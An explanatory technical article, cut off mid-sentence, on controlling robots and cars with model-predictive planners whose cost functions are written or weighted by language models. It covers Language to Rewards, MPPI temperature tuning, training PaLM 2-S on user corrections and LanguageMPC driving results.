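# Robot control through reward and cost functions written by language models

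## How an optimizing controller turns a cost function into motion

A cost function is a formula that assigns a number to each state and action of a robot, where lower is better. A reward function is the same formula with its sign reversed, so higher is better. For decades, engineers have written these functions by hand and used a numerical procedure, the optimizer, to search for the movements that score best. In the robots described here, a person gives an instruction in ordinary words and a large language model writes or adjusts the cost function, but only the optimizer determines the robot's movements.

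Take the instruction "stand up on two feet", given to a four-legged robot with three joints in each leg. Its twelve motors need twelve torques, and they need new ones many times a second. The right torque at the left hip depends on the angle of that hip, on how fast the torso is already tipping and on which feet touch the floor, and a few milliseconds later it is a different torque. The goal, on the other hand, holds still. The torso should be vertical, and its centre should be about 0.65 metres up, where on four feet it would be at 0.3. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, contrast "robot standing up" with "applying 15 Nm to hip motor", and observe that people give instructions of the first kind. (Even so, their prompt supplies the two heights; the language model does not have to guess them.)

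Language models also fail at motor commands because their training text contains so few of them, according to Yu and Xia (2023) in *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, Google's plain-language account of the same work. This may matter less over time, since vision-language-action models already map camera images and instructions straight to actions, though Cicek, Er and Oguz (2026) note in *CoRAL* that these models depend on large sets of robot demonstrations. The first argument seems likely to hold for longer, because a torque goes out of date in milliseconds however good the model that chose it.

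Researchers were turning language into rewards before today's language models existed. Yu and colleagues list earlier systems that trained a model for one domain, such as pushing objects or opening drawers, to map instructions to reward values or constraints. These systems needed a lot of language-labeled data. In 2022, Sharma and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations to translate a person's corrections into cost functions, which an optimizer then minimized. Yu and colleagues instead prompted GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old, without training a model for the task.

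### The total cost of a plan

The state $s_t$ is a list of numbers that describes the robot and the objects around it at time step $t$: the position and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and how fast each of these is changing. The action $a_t$ is whatever the controller commands during that step, for instance the twelve torques. A dynamics model $f$, usually a physics simulator, predicts the next state from the two, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Starting from the present state and applying a sequence of $H$ actions to the model produces one simulated future, a rollout. Its total cost is

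$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t, a_t) + \phi(s_H)$$

where $c$ is the cost function, $H$ is the horizon (how many steps ahead the planner simulates) and $\phi$ is an optional extra cost on the last state, which stands in for everything that comes after it.

The cost function is usually a weighted sum of terms. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) introduced MuJoCo MPC, the planning software that Yu and colleagues later used. Each cost term in MuJoCo MPC has three parts. A residual measures how far a quantity is from its target, a norm such as the square converts the residual to a nonnegative number, and a weight sets the term's importance relative to the others. For a torso height $h$ with a target of 0.65, the residual is $h - 0.65$. When the robot stands on four feet, $h$ is 0.3 and the squared error is $(0.3 - 0.65)^2$, or about 0.12. The error falls to zero as the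 torso rises to the target height.

For a simulated humanoid that has to stand, Howell and colleagues wrote six such terms. The height of the head above the feet and the balance of the centre of mass over the feet each have a weight of 100. The other weights are 10 for the lateral velocity of the centre of mass, 1 for the alignment of the torso with the centre of mass, 0.025 for control effort and 0.01 for joint velocity. No term describes how to get up, but a humanoid that starts on the floor still does, because rollouts in which the head rises have a lower cost than rollouts in which it stays down.

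### One cycle of model-predictive control

Model-predictive control (MPC) searches for a plan that scores low on the cost function while the robot is moving. Howell and colleagues trace it to the late 1960s, and engineers have since applied it to chemical plants, road vehicles and walking humanoids. For the robot that is trying to stand, one cycle goes as follows.

1. Sensors, and software that interprets them, supply the current state.
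2. The planner simulates one or more candidate action sequences from that state over the horizon.
3. The cost function scores the rollouts, and the optimizer uses the scores to improve the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the improved plan.
5. The planner shifts the rest of the plan forward by one step, keeps it as the starting guess, and begins again from a new measurement.

The controller carries out only the first action before planning again because the simulator is never quite right. The floor may be more slippery than in the model, or somebody may push the robot, and the next measurement lets the planner correct for this. The controller can still use the rest of the old plan. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies this scheme to a car, describes the shifted plan as the typical warm start for the next optimization, and a good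 starting guess needs only small corrections. Howell and colleagues argue that it usually makes no sense to take more than one optimization step per cycle, because the problem will have changed by the time the planner finds the exact minimum.

The scheme needs a simulator that runs much faster than real time. MuJoCo, the physics engine in their software, simulates the humanoid, with its 27 degrees of freedom, about 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread. A half-second rollout therefore takes an eighth of a millisecond, and one thread can run about eighty in ten milliseconds. In their examples, a complete plan update took between 1 and 20 milliseconds. The total cost in MPC leaves out events beyond the horizon, so a plan can have a low total and still not lead to the goal.

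### Planners that use gradients and planners that use samples

Some planners use derivatives to improve the plan. iLQG (iterative linear quadratic Gaussian) simulates the current plan and computes how a small change in each state or action would alter the next state and the cost. It then works backwards from the last step, finding a better action for each step and a feedback rule that corrects small deviations. Finally, it tries several update sizes in parallel and keeps the best result. Yu and colleagues chose iLQG for the legged robot because it produces smooth, accurate motion.

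Derivatives are less useful when a robot hand has to touch things. A fingertip just above a cube exerts no force on it, so moving the finger slightly does not affect the cube, and the gradient does not show that contact would help. In the tutorial and survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, Honda (2025) adds that gradient-based solvers can depend heavily on the starting guess and get stuck in local minima, and that they may not work at all on a cost function with jumps unless it is smoothed first.

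Sampling planners need only the score of each rollout. Predictive sampling, the simplest of them, simulates the current plan alongside many copies with random noise added, then keeps the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Because the current plan is among the candidates, the update cannot raise the predicted cost. Howell and colleagues offered the method as a teaching baseline and found it surprisingly competitive with iLQG. Yu and colleagues used it to control a simulated arm with a dexterous hand.

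The number of samples that plain random search needs grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. A common remedy is to sample a few points and draw a smooth curve through them, so that the search covers only those points instead of a separate action at every step. Faster hardware also helps. In *Do My Samples Help?*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) measured how many rollouts a single graphics card could simulate fast enough to control a robot arm. The card simulated about 14,000 rollouts per plan at ten plans a second for pushing an object, and about 3,600 per plan at twenty plans a second for balancing a rolling object. These are upper limits, measured without the overheads of a physical robot.

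### How MPPI weights its rollouts

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also adds noise to the current plan and simulates the results, but it averages the samples instead of picking one. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, derived the version in common use and drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track with it, replanning 40 times a second over more than 100 kilometres. If rollout $k$ has total cost $S_k$, its weight is

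$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-S_k/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-S_j/\lambda)}$$

and the new plan is the average of the sampled action sequences under these weights. The number $\lambda$ is the temperature. (Williams and colleagues call it the inverse temperature, though it sits in the same place in the formula.) A low temperature concentrates the weight on the cheapest rollouts, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose three rollouts have costs of 1, 2 and 5, and their first actions apply 10, 14 and −5 newton-metres to a hip joint. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the planner commands the weighted average, 10.9 newton-metres. The table shows what happens at the same temperature when every cost is ten times smaller or larger.

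| Costs of the three rollouts | Weights | Torque after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 | 7.5 Nm |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 10.9 Nm |
| 10, 20, 50 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 10.0 Nm |

The ratios between the costs are the same in every row, and so is the ranking. Predictive sampling would pick the first rollout each time. MPPI goes from nearly ignoring the costs to ignoring two of the three rollouts, so the overall scale of the cost function matters to it as well as the ratios. (Adding a constant to every cost changes nothing, because only the differences affect the weights.)

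Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* that the average becomes a noisy estimate when the weights collapse onto a few rollouts. When the weights stay nearly equal, the plan improves slowly. The right temperature also differs between tasks. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) reports testing temperatures from 0.25 to 512 on four simulated tasks and selecting 4 for one task, 64 for two and 128 for the last.

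This is awkward when a language model writes the costs. An engineer can tune the temperature after looking at typical cost values, but a cost function written at run time can come in any scale. Doubling every weight in the cost function has the same effect as halving the temperature. The appendix to *CoRAL*, whose cost functions come from GPT-4o (a 2024 model), calls a fixed temperature brittle for this reason. The system therefore picks a new temperature at every planning step. It computes $1/\sum_k w_k^2$, a measure of how many rollouts effectively share the weight, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the result is about a fifth of the 256 rollouts it simulates. In the table that measure is 2.9 in the first row, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. A cost function ten times larger then gets a temperature ten times higher, so again only the ratios matter.

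Averaging can also fail in a way that no temperature rule fully prevents. If half the good rollouts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average can go straight into it. Honda surveys methods that choose one side.

### Planning at run time and training beforehand

Reinforcement learning optimizes the same kind of function, but does so before the robot is put to work. A training procedure runs the robot through many simulated attempts and adjusts a policy, typically a neural network that maps the robot's observations to its actions, to maximize the reward it collects. After training, the policy stays fixed, and the robot evaluates it to choose each action without searching or using a simulator. Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes whole reward programs, works this way.

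Training a policy and using MPC differ mostly in when the computation happens. Training is slow, takes a lot of simulated experience, and has to be repeated for each new reward function. Under MPC, a new cost function takes effect at the next plan, a fraction of a second later, so a person can watch the robot, ask for a correction and see the result. But MPC needs a fast enough model and a good estimate of the state the whole time it runs. It also plans only as far as its horizon, whereas a policy can learn the value of actions whose benefits come much later.

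The timing also matters for safety, because people can test a trained policy in simulation before it runs on hardware, whereas a planner acts immediately on each cost function it receives. The two approaches can also be combined. Howell and colleagues suggest placing a learned estimate of future cost at the end of each rollout, which is one way to supply the term $\phi$.

### Soft penalties and hard constraints

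A person who wants the robot to keep out of a region can use a soft penalty or a hard constraint. A soft penalty is an extra cost term. *DM-MPPI* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the total cost is the goal cost plus the control cost plus $\rho$ times the amount of violation. Suppose a shortcut through the forbidden region saves 8 units of goal cost and has a violation of 1. The shortcut lowers the total cost if $\rho = 5$ but raises it if $\rho = 10$. A hard constraint is a condition that the optimizer must satisfy, however much cost a violation would save.

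In MPPI, hard limits are much easier to enforce on actions than on outcomes. Honda describes clamping every sampled action to its permitted range before simulating it. A weighted average of torques within the motor's limits is also within those limits, so the final action respects them too. But averaging collision-free rollouts can still produce a collision, as the example of passing left or right showed. Williams and colleagues kept their car on the track with cost functions that jump at the boundary, which sampling permits because it needs no derivatives. This works in practice, but a large penalty only discourages leaving the track and does not rule it out. The framework itself also does not guarantee that the robot will remain stable.

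Designers sometimes want a cost term to be soft. In CoRAL, Cicek and colleagues have the language model propose a region where the gripper should touch an object. They give the planner a point from that region as a soft attraction, so the planner can settle on a better point nearby if the proposal is slightly off.

A cost function is misspecified when it differs from what the person wanted, and the optimizer still minimizes it as written. For example, the language model in CoRAL occasionally set one weight a thousand times higher than another, so the term with the smaller weight had almost no effect on the plan.

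### Three rates

Language models are too slow to run inside the control loop, but this design does not require them to. In Cicek and colleagues' system, the language model updates the cost function about once a second, the MPPI planner runs ten times a second, and a joint controller runs a thousand times a second to keep the arm compliant when it touches something. Planners can run faster than this. Williams and colleagues' car replanned 40 times a second, and the update times Howell and colleagues report correspond to 50 or more plans a second. The language model can also run much less often. In many systems it writes one cost function at the start of a task, then does nothing until someone gives a new instruction.

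The layers run asynchronously. In Dierking and colleagues' framework, the planner publishes a smooth curve of future actions whenever it finishes one, and the faster controller reads its commands off the latest curve. Because the robot keeps moving while the planner computes, the planner first simulates the state forward by the measured delay and plans from where the robot will be. A late answer from the language model causes less trouble than a late plan, since the planner keeps using its current cost function. Howell and colleagues had sketched this division in 2022, before anyone had attached a language model to their software. They proposed a high-level agent that would set the planner's cost function at a much lower frequency than torque control requires.

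## Language to Rewards and its fixed menu of reward terms

In June 2023, a Google DeepMind team introduced Language to Rewards, a system that uses GPT-4 to set the planner's cost function. Engineers first write a short menu of cost terms for each type of robot. GPT-4 then chooses terms from the menu and fills in their target values.

Yu and colleagues would have preferred to let the language model write the whole reward function, but they judged this still too hard for the models of 2023. A user who wanted to correct a mistake would also have had to understand the code. With the fixed menu of terms, the user can read an English description of the motion instead.

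### From an instruction to a program

GPT-4 works in two steps, with a separate prompt for each. In the first step it expands the user's instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template. The template for the four-legged robot has blanks like these:

```
... the torso should pitch upward at [NUM: 0.0] degrees
... torso center should be at [NUM: 0.3] meters
[optional] front_left foot lifted to [NUM: 0.0] meters high
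```

Some blanks hold a default number that GPT-4 replaces, and others offer a choice, such as between facing a compass direction and turning at a certain speed. Optional lines cover the position and stepping rhythm of each foot, and a rule under the template requires GPT-4 to leave them out unless the task needs them. Another rule requires it to assume that "the robot is capable of doing anything". This presumably keeps GPT-4 from refusing difficult requests, but it also means that only the simulator accounts for what the robot's body can do.

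In the second step, GPT-4 converts the description into a short Python program. The program may call only the functions that the prompt lists.

| Robot | Function | What GPT-4 fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | `set_torso_targets` | Height, pitch and roll; a location or a velocity; a heading or a turning speed |
| Quadruped | `set_feet_pos_parameters` | Height, forward reach and inward shift of one foot |
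| Quadruped | `set_feet_stepping_parameters` | Frequency, timing and size of one foot's steps, and the share of time it spends in the air |
| Arm and hand | `set_l2_distance_reward` | Two things to bring together, such as the palm and an apple |
| Arm and hand | `set_obj_orientation_reward` | An object and an angle |
| Arm and hand | `set_obj_z_position_reward` | An object and a height |
| Arm and hand | `set_joint_fraction_reward` | The drawer or the faucet, and how far to open it, from 0 to 1 |

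Both robots also have one function that resets the cost function to its defaults and another that runs the motion for a given number of seconds. The prompt includes one sample program, which puts the quadruped in a pointless pose with its torso 0.1 metres off the floor and rolled by 15 degrees. Yu and colleagues wanted the sample to show the format of an answer without teaching GPT-4 any particular task. The prompt's remaining rules forbid inventing new functions and calculating the positions of objects.

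For the instruction to stand upright like a human, GPT-4 wrote a program with these lines, among others:

```
set_torso_targets(0.65, np.deg2rad(90), ...)
...
set_feet_pos_parameters("front_left", 0.65, None, None)
...
set_feet_pos_parameters("front_right", 0.65, None, None)
```

The first line sets the torso's height to 0.65 metres and its pitch to 90 degrees. The other two raise the front paws, and `None` switches off the terms for their forward and sideways position. The rest of the program keeps the hind feet on the floor. No line describes how the robot should get up, as with Howell and colleagues' humanoid.

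### What GPT-4 can change

The cost function has the form that MuJoCo MPC expects:

$$c(s, a) = \sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

The residual $r_i$, the norm $n_i$ and the weight $w_i$ are as before. The new symbol $\psi_i$ stands for the target values, such as the height of 0.65 metres. The norm must be twice differentiable, with its minimum at zero. Every term in this system uses the square as its norm.

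Yu and colleagues write in their appendix that GPT-4 can adjust the targets in this formula but can change a weight only by setting it to zero, which switches the term off. In their main text, they write that it modulates all the targets and weights. The function list supports the appendix, because none of the functions has an argument for a weight. The engineers chose the default weights by hand, aiming for terms of about the same magnitude.

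| Quadruped term | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Torso height | 1.0 |
| Torso pitch | 0.6 |
| Torso location; heading | 0.3 each |
| Torso roll; forward, sideways and turning speed | 0.1 each |
| Foot position, forward and sideways | 1 each |
| Foot height | 2 |

GPT-4 can set a higher target for the torso's height, but it cannot give height more weight than pitch. It has more control over gaits. A stepping foot's target height follows a sine wave cut off at zero, and GPT-4 sets the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. To produce a trot, it gives diagonal feet the same phase.

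### How units decide which term dominates

Take the robot on all fours at the moment when the upright program arrives. Its torso is 0.35 metres too low, and since the height term has a weight of 1.0, it costs the 0.12 worked out earlier. The pitch is wrong by 90 degrees, which is 1.571 radians, so the pitch term costs $0.6 \times 1.571^2$, or about 1.48. Height has the larger weight, yet pitch costs twelve times as much, simply because a right angle in radians is a bigger number than 35 centimetres in metres. (The front paws, each 0.65 metres below their targets at a weight of 2, add about 1.7 between them.)

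With the same weights and the same pose, other units would give very different costs.

| Units | Height cost | Pitch cost |
|---|---|---|
| Metres and radians | 0.12 | 1.48 |
| Centimetres and radians | 1,225 | 1.48 |
| Metres and degrees | 0.12 | 4,860 |

Because the errors are squared, the imbalance is greatest at the start. Tilting the torso by the first 4 degrees lowers the total cost as much as raising it by the whole 35 centimetres. The two terms are much closer near the target, where a height error of 5 centimetres adds 0.0025 to the cost and a pitch error of 5 degrees adds 0.0046. The engineers' description of the terms as having the "same magnitude" is therefore accurate only for small errors.

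For standing up, this does little harm. The robot can reach the target height and the target pitch together, which makes both terms zero whatever their weights. The weights matter when the targets conflict. In a variant of the system without the template, one of GPT-4's programs for the same task set targets of 0.6 metres for torso height, 0.3 metres for raising the front paws and zero for pitch, which describes a level torso at twice its normal height. On all fours, the robot's penalty is 0.09 for its height and 0.36 for the two paws. Standing upright would add a penalty of 1.48 for pitch alone, so the robot scores better under this program by staying down. A heavier weight on height might have outweighed the wrong pitch target, but GPT-4 had no way to set one.

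### Seventeen tasks in simulation

Yu and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks for the quadruped and eight for a 27-joint robot arm and dexterous hand. The quadruped's tasks included facing the sunrise, rolling over, spinning with two paws lifted and standing upright. The hand had to lift, flip and move objects, turn on a faucet and open a drawer. The appendix to the conference version lists three more gaits for the quadruped, though Yu and colleagues still count 17 tasks. For each task GPT-4 wrote ten programs, and the planner ran each program 50 times. The repeated runs help distinguish a bad program, which fails nearly every time, from a good one that occasionally fails by chance.

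Language to Rewards solved about 90% of the tasks, compared with about 50% for Code as Policies (2022), a method in which a language model writes code that calls preset skills, without a cost function. Language to Rewards had a notably higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks and did about as well on the others.

The team also plotted a pass rate, the share of tasks solved when the system generates several programs for each task and keeps the best one. Finding the best one is easy in simulation because the evaluation has a test for each task. For example, a lifted object has to stay above 0.4 metres for one second, and the drawer has to open fully. A user at home has no such test and would have to watch each attempt.

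The gap between 90% and 50% also depends on which three skills the comparison method had for each robot. The quadruped could face a direction, walk and set its joint angles, while the hand could move to a point, open and close. Asked to turn on the faucet, GPT-4 wrote one program that moved the palm to the handle, then closed and opened the hand, with no step to turn the handle. An engineer could have added a skill for turning faucets, just as an engineer added a reward term for how far the faucet is open, which comes close to stating the task. The result suggests that a short list of reward terms covers more tasks than an equally short list of skills, because the optimizer works out movements that nobody listed. It does not show that rewards work better than skills in general.

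The team then removed the template, so GPT-4 wrote the code directly from the instruction. This variant succeeded at some tasks but failed at others that required more reasoning. For example, when asked to open the drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward term for the drawer being open but left out the one that brings the hand to the handle.

The default weights show why that omission makes the task fail. The drawer term has a weight of 10, and a closed drawer is off target by 1, so the term adds 10 to the cost of every rollout in which the hand fails to catch the handle. If the hand starts some distance away, that is nearly every rollout, and the planner cannot tell the better ones from the worse ones. The term for the distance between palm and handle has a weight of 5. If the palm starts 30 centimetres away, this term adds only 0.45 to the cost, but that amount shrinks as the hand gets closer.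 Once the hand is at the handle, the planner can discover that pulling the drawer open removes the drawer term's 10.

The template prevents the mistake because its required first line is about where the palm should go. In effect, the engineers had already supplied the step that GPT-4 often missed in 2023, though a current model might well include it unprompted.

The rules in the prompts also helped. Performance fell when the team deleted all of them except those on answer format, and cutting the rules for writing code hurt more than cutting those for describing the motion. Given a correct program, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks. Success varied more on standing on two feet and setting a banana upright, because the motion is dynamic or needs precision.

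### Correcting the robot in conversation

Yu and colleagues demonstrate how a user can correct the robot while it moves, with a moonwalk taught in four instructions.

The first instruction gets the quadruped onto its hind legs. In the second, the user tells GPT-4 to ignore the height of the front paws, and GPT-4 removes the two lines that set it. Third, the user asks for a moonwalk. GPT-4 gives the torso a backward velocity of 0.2 metres per second and has the hind feet step alternately, but it makes the feet swing backward as well, so the robot just walks backward. The user then explains that in a moonwalk the feet swing as if they were moving forward, and asks for a speed of 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 changes only the swing of both hind feet, from −0.2 to 0.2, and the velocity, from −0.2 to −0.5.

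The moonwalk shows well how a cost function can be corrected in words, but it is poor evidence of what a real robot could do. According to Google DeepMind's *language to reward 2023*, the code released with the paper, the simulated robot in the moonwalk had unrealistically strong actuators. Moonwalking is impossible with the robot model in that code.

In the second dialogue, the user has the arm put an apple in a drawer, and the instructions are stages of the task instead of corrections. Each program starts by resetting the cost function. The first program brings the palm to the drawer handle and opens the drawer. The second brings the palm to the apple and the apple to the centre of the drawer, and includes a term that keeps the drawer open. The user mentions that the drawer is on the floor, so the hand doesn't have to lift the apple. The fourth program closes the drawer.

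The third instruction is to release the apple and move the hand away. GPT-4's program for it has a single term, which rewards returning the palm to its rest position. No term rewards letting go, and a hand that carried the apple with it would have scored just as well, so the release depended on how the planner happened to move the fingers. The user also did all the sequencing, since one program could not contain several stages.

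### The real arm and the term that slows it down

The team ran the hardware tests on a mobile robot with one arm. A vision model found the objects in the camera image, and software fitted a box around each one and placed the boxes in the simulator. In ten attempts at each task, the robot picked up an apple seven times and a Rubik's cube seven times, and opened a drawer eight times. With so few attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

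The arm also did not use the main advantage of MPC, which is replanning as the robot moves. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), which built on the system, reports that MuJoCo MPC planned a trajectory in the simulated copy of the scene and the robot then carried it out without responding to changes around it. These tests therefore show that GPT-4's programs led to usable plans, but they show little about control with replanning.

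The planner often found movements that were too fast and too dexterous for real hardware. Liang and colleagues saw the same with a simulated three-fingered hand, which sometimes flicked objects across the workspace or juggled them to turn them in mid-air. Such movements are cheap in a simulator if the cost function contains nothing against them. For the real arm, Yu and colleagues added a term with several parts. (They give no units for the thresholds, but metres, radians and seconds seem likely.)

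| What costs extra | When it applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the gripper | Above 0.3 | 3 |
| Speed of the joints | Above 0.7 | 1 |
| Speed of the object | Always | 0.05 |
| Difference in speed between gripper and object | Within 0.1 of the object | 0.1 |
| A gripper that is not open | Farther than 0.1 from the object | 0.4 |
| A gripper that is not closed | Within 0.1 of the object | 0.4 |

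The upper rows slow the robot down. The last two describe how to grasp, by approaching with the gripper open and then closing it. Here too the engineers put some of their own knowledge into the menu. The whole term is a soft penalty, so the arm can still exceed the speed thresholds if the task terms outweigh it. In the published examples, a line in the generated program adds the term, next to the lines for the task, so the penalty would not apply if that line were omitted.

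### Training the language model on its corrections

Corrections to GPT-4 lasted only as long as the conversation, so the next user who wanted a moonwalk would have had to explain it again. Liang and colleagues tried to make corrections last by training PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google model that is also long out of date, on records of past teaching sessions.

They first made the menu of reward terms more flexible. A single prompt replaces the two steps, and the model writes its reasoning as comments between the lines of code. Many functions have a weight that the model can set. For example, to make a gripper let go of an apple, it sets the weight on the distance between them to zero. For the three-fingered hand, it can use a weight of −1 to push two objects apart. The model can also write a condition for moving to the next stage, such as waiting until the apple is 0.25 metres up before passing it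 to the other arm.

Then 35 people who were not researchers or engineers taught 78 tasks to five robots, which included a robot dog, a pair of arms and the three-fingered hand. They typed instructions, watched the simulated robot and commented on its behaviour but not its code. Each session ended when the user declared success or after seven rounds of feedback. The training data consisted of 299 successful sessions from the first phase, covering 51 of the tasks, along with reworded copies of the users' messages. The other 27 tasks were for testing.

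Liang and colleagues trained two versions of the model. One learned to skip straight to the final, successful program. The other learned to predict the rest of the conversation, including the user's messages. This second version generates eight possible continuations, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest turns and outputs only its first program. It repeats this process after the user's next message. The method is called Language Model Predictive Control because it copies model-predictive control, with messages and programs in place of states and torques. The robot's movements still come from MuJoCo MPC, a separate planner.

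In the tests, users did not know which model they were talking to. The results on the 27 test tasks were as follows.

| Model | Sessions that succeeded | On the first message | After corrections | Messages per successful session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S without training | 39.4% | 17.5% | 21.9% | 2.4 |
| PaLM 2-S with similar past examples in its prompt | 51.9% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 2.0 |
| Trained to write the final program | 59.4% | 41.7% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
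| Trained to predict the conversation | 66.3% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 1.9 |

Liang and colleagues describe the fall from 2.4 to 1.9 as a drop in corrections, but the count includes the first instruction, so the average successful session went from 1.4 corrections to 0.9. That change is modest, and the success rates are more informative. When the first program failed, the untrained model recovered in 27% of sessions, the model trained to write the final program in 31%, and the model trained to predict conversations in 48%. Learning to predict what users say next seems to have made the model better at responding to corrections. Liang and colleagues suggest combining the two trained models, with one answering the first message and the other handling corrections.

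Users' success with the untrained model hardly changed between the first and second halves of the study, which suggests that the gains did not come from users becoming better teachers. The training also carried over to other robots. A model trained on three of the robots did 31.5 percentage points better than the untrained one on the other two, even though these had different function lists. Results for single tasks mean little because the median number of sessions per combination of model and task was only four.

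Part of the gain came from imitating good teachers. The team labeled the sessions of the ten most successful users and then always ran the model with that label, as if one of those users were typing. On the only two robots where the team checked this, removing the label lowered success on test tasks by 10.5 points for the model that predicts conversations and by 26.1 points for the other model. The best teachers gave fewer exact numbers than the rest and were kinder, though Liang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. One of these teachers advised others to "think of talking to a toddler" who knows words like yaw and pitch.

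On real robots, the conversation-predicting model succeeded in 75% of sessions across eight tasks and the untrained model in 54%, with four or five sessions per task. The robot dog could not run MuJoCo MPC on board, so the team trained a small neural network to imitate the planner. Its inputs include the cost weights and targets, so the language model can still steer the robot by changing the cost function, as long as the request resembles something from the network's training. Hopping while turning did not resemble anything in that training. The dog managed it in every simulated session but in only one of four real ones, and in the real sessions it often tripped after a few hops.

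### Limits

Engineers have to write a new template for every type of robot body, and Yu and colleagues hope future work can automate this. They also point out that some requests are hard to put into words. For example, a video might convey "walk gracefully" better than a sentence.

Language to Rewards describes the menu as a trade-off. The menu makes the system more stable, because GPT-4 has fewer ways to go wrong, but GPT-4 cannot express anything that the engineers did not foresee. GPT-4 also cannot make the cost function change over time, except for the rhythm of the feet. The follow-up's weights and waiting conditions relax these limits without letting the model write new terms. Eureka, later in 2023, used no menu.

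Liang and colleagues report that their training works only if the original model already succeeds some of the time, because the model learns from successful sessions. A second round of training on newly collected sessions brought no improvement. The planner also needs a lot of computing power. Each user had a machine with 128 processor cores, yet the simulation of the three-fingered hand ran at only 15% of real-time speed.

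## Adjusting the cost weights of a driving planner

In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 could set targets but could change a weight only by switching off the corresponding term. Driving mostly requires changing the weights, because a planner has to account for the same few factors on almost every trip, but the importance of each one varies. Engineers can therefore write the cost terms once and have a language model set the weights.

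In a typical driving cost function, the speed term grows with the gap between the car's speed and a reference speed, and the lane term grows with the car's sideways distance from a reference path. Other terms penalize large steering angles, quick steering changes, and hard acceleration or braking. A collision term grows as other vehicles get closer or as the estimated probability of hitting them rises. These terms often conflict. For example, overtaking a slow van brings the car nearer to its reference speed but requires leaving the lane, steering more, and accepting some risk of collision.

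The weights settle conflicts between cost terms, and engineers usually tune them by hand and then leave them fixed. But a passenger who feels sick needs a heavier weight on acceleration than one about to miss a train. The right weights also depend on the road. A lane-keeping weight that holds the car steady on a motorway also makes it less likely to steer around a parked lorry. In *LanguageMPC*, Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023) call a universal set of weights and terms impractical for this reason. They also warn that a more complicated cost function may be less robust, so they kept the terms simple and had a language model change the weights.

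### LanguageMPC

LanguageMPC used GPT-3.5, which was already behind GPT-4 in 2023 and is now many generations old. Software described the traffic in words, and every few seconds GPT-3.5 predicted which of three paths each vehicle would take and marked the vehicles that the planner should attend to. It also chose a range of acceleration and steering, and the midpoint became a suggested action. Finally, it picked weights from a predefined pool to balance following the route, following the suggested action, driving smoothly and keeping a safe distance.

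The weight on the suggested action determines how closely the planner follows the language model. Before a left turn across oncoming traffic, GPT-3.5 suggested that the car stop and wait, and gave this suggestion a large weight. Deviating from it then added more to the total cost than falling behind on the route, so the planner stopped the car.

The language model's choice of which vehicles to mark matters at least as much as the weights. The software sets an unmarked vehicle's data to zero, which removes that vehicle from the safety term. In one example, GPT-3.5 left a car waiting to turn left unmarked, correctly, because the car was giving way. If the car had not given way, the safety term would not have made the planner avoid it, however large the safety weight.

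Sha and colleagues tested the system in a traffic simulator on 25 difficult scenes for each of five situations. They compared it with a carefully tuned planner that used the same kind of cost function with fixed weights.

| Situation | Collisions, fixed weights | Collisions, LanguageMPC | Travel time, fixed weights | Travel time, LanguageMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with traffic lights | 2 | 0 | 17.7 s | 25.7 s |
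| Junction without traffic lights | 2 | 0 | 30.7 s | 42.2 s |
| Lane driving | 0 | 0 | 6.8 s | 6.7 s |
| Roundabout | 1 | 0 | 30.4 s | 31.9 s |
| Sudden obstacle | 8 | 3 | 17.3 s | 16.7 s |

Collisions fell from 13 to 3 over the 125 scenes. The results list all three as collisions with sudden obstacles, although Sha and colleagues write that the system had none. Four policies trained with reinforcement learning each had between 25 and 31 collisions, but LanguageMPC took about 40% longer at junctions.

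It is unclear how much of this came from the weights, because the team never tested them separately from the suggested actions. The team did test other parts of the system separately at junctions without traffic lights, using a score that combines delay, close distances and the braking of other cars, where lower is better. The fixed weights scored 235.6. Adding only the predictions and marks lowered the score to 218.5, while adding only the suggested actions and the weights lowered it to 167.8. The full system scored 145.7, so the suggested actions and weights together accounted for most of the improvement.

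GPT-3.5 took about 2.5 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. In emergencies, a simple rule let it skip the predictions and marks, which cut the delay to under 1.5 seconds. But all the remaining collisions happened in the emergency scenes. Sha and colleagues list events that unfold in less than a second as a limitation of the approach.

### A scale car with the language model on board

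LanguageMPC queried a language model in the cloud, which a moving car cannot always reach. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) put small language models on the onboard computer of a one-tenth-scale car.

The system has two modules. The first, DecisionxLLM, receives the person's instruction and about two seconds of measurements, including the car's speed, its distance from the racing line and the walls, and whether it has crashed. It then decides whether the car's behaviour should change and, if so, describes the change in words. The second, MPCxLLM, turns that description into new controller settings. Its prompt contains the cost function and a list of the settings with their permitted ranges. Either module can also get short hints from a stored collection, for example that the car normally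 drives at 5 to 7 metres per second, or that a wall less than 0.4 metres away counts as close.

The main part of the cost at each step is

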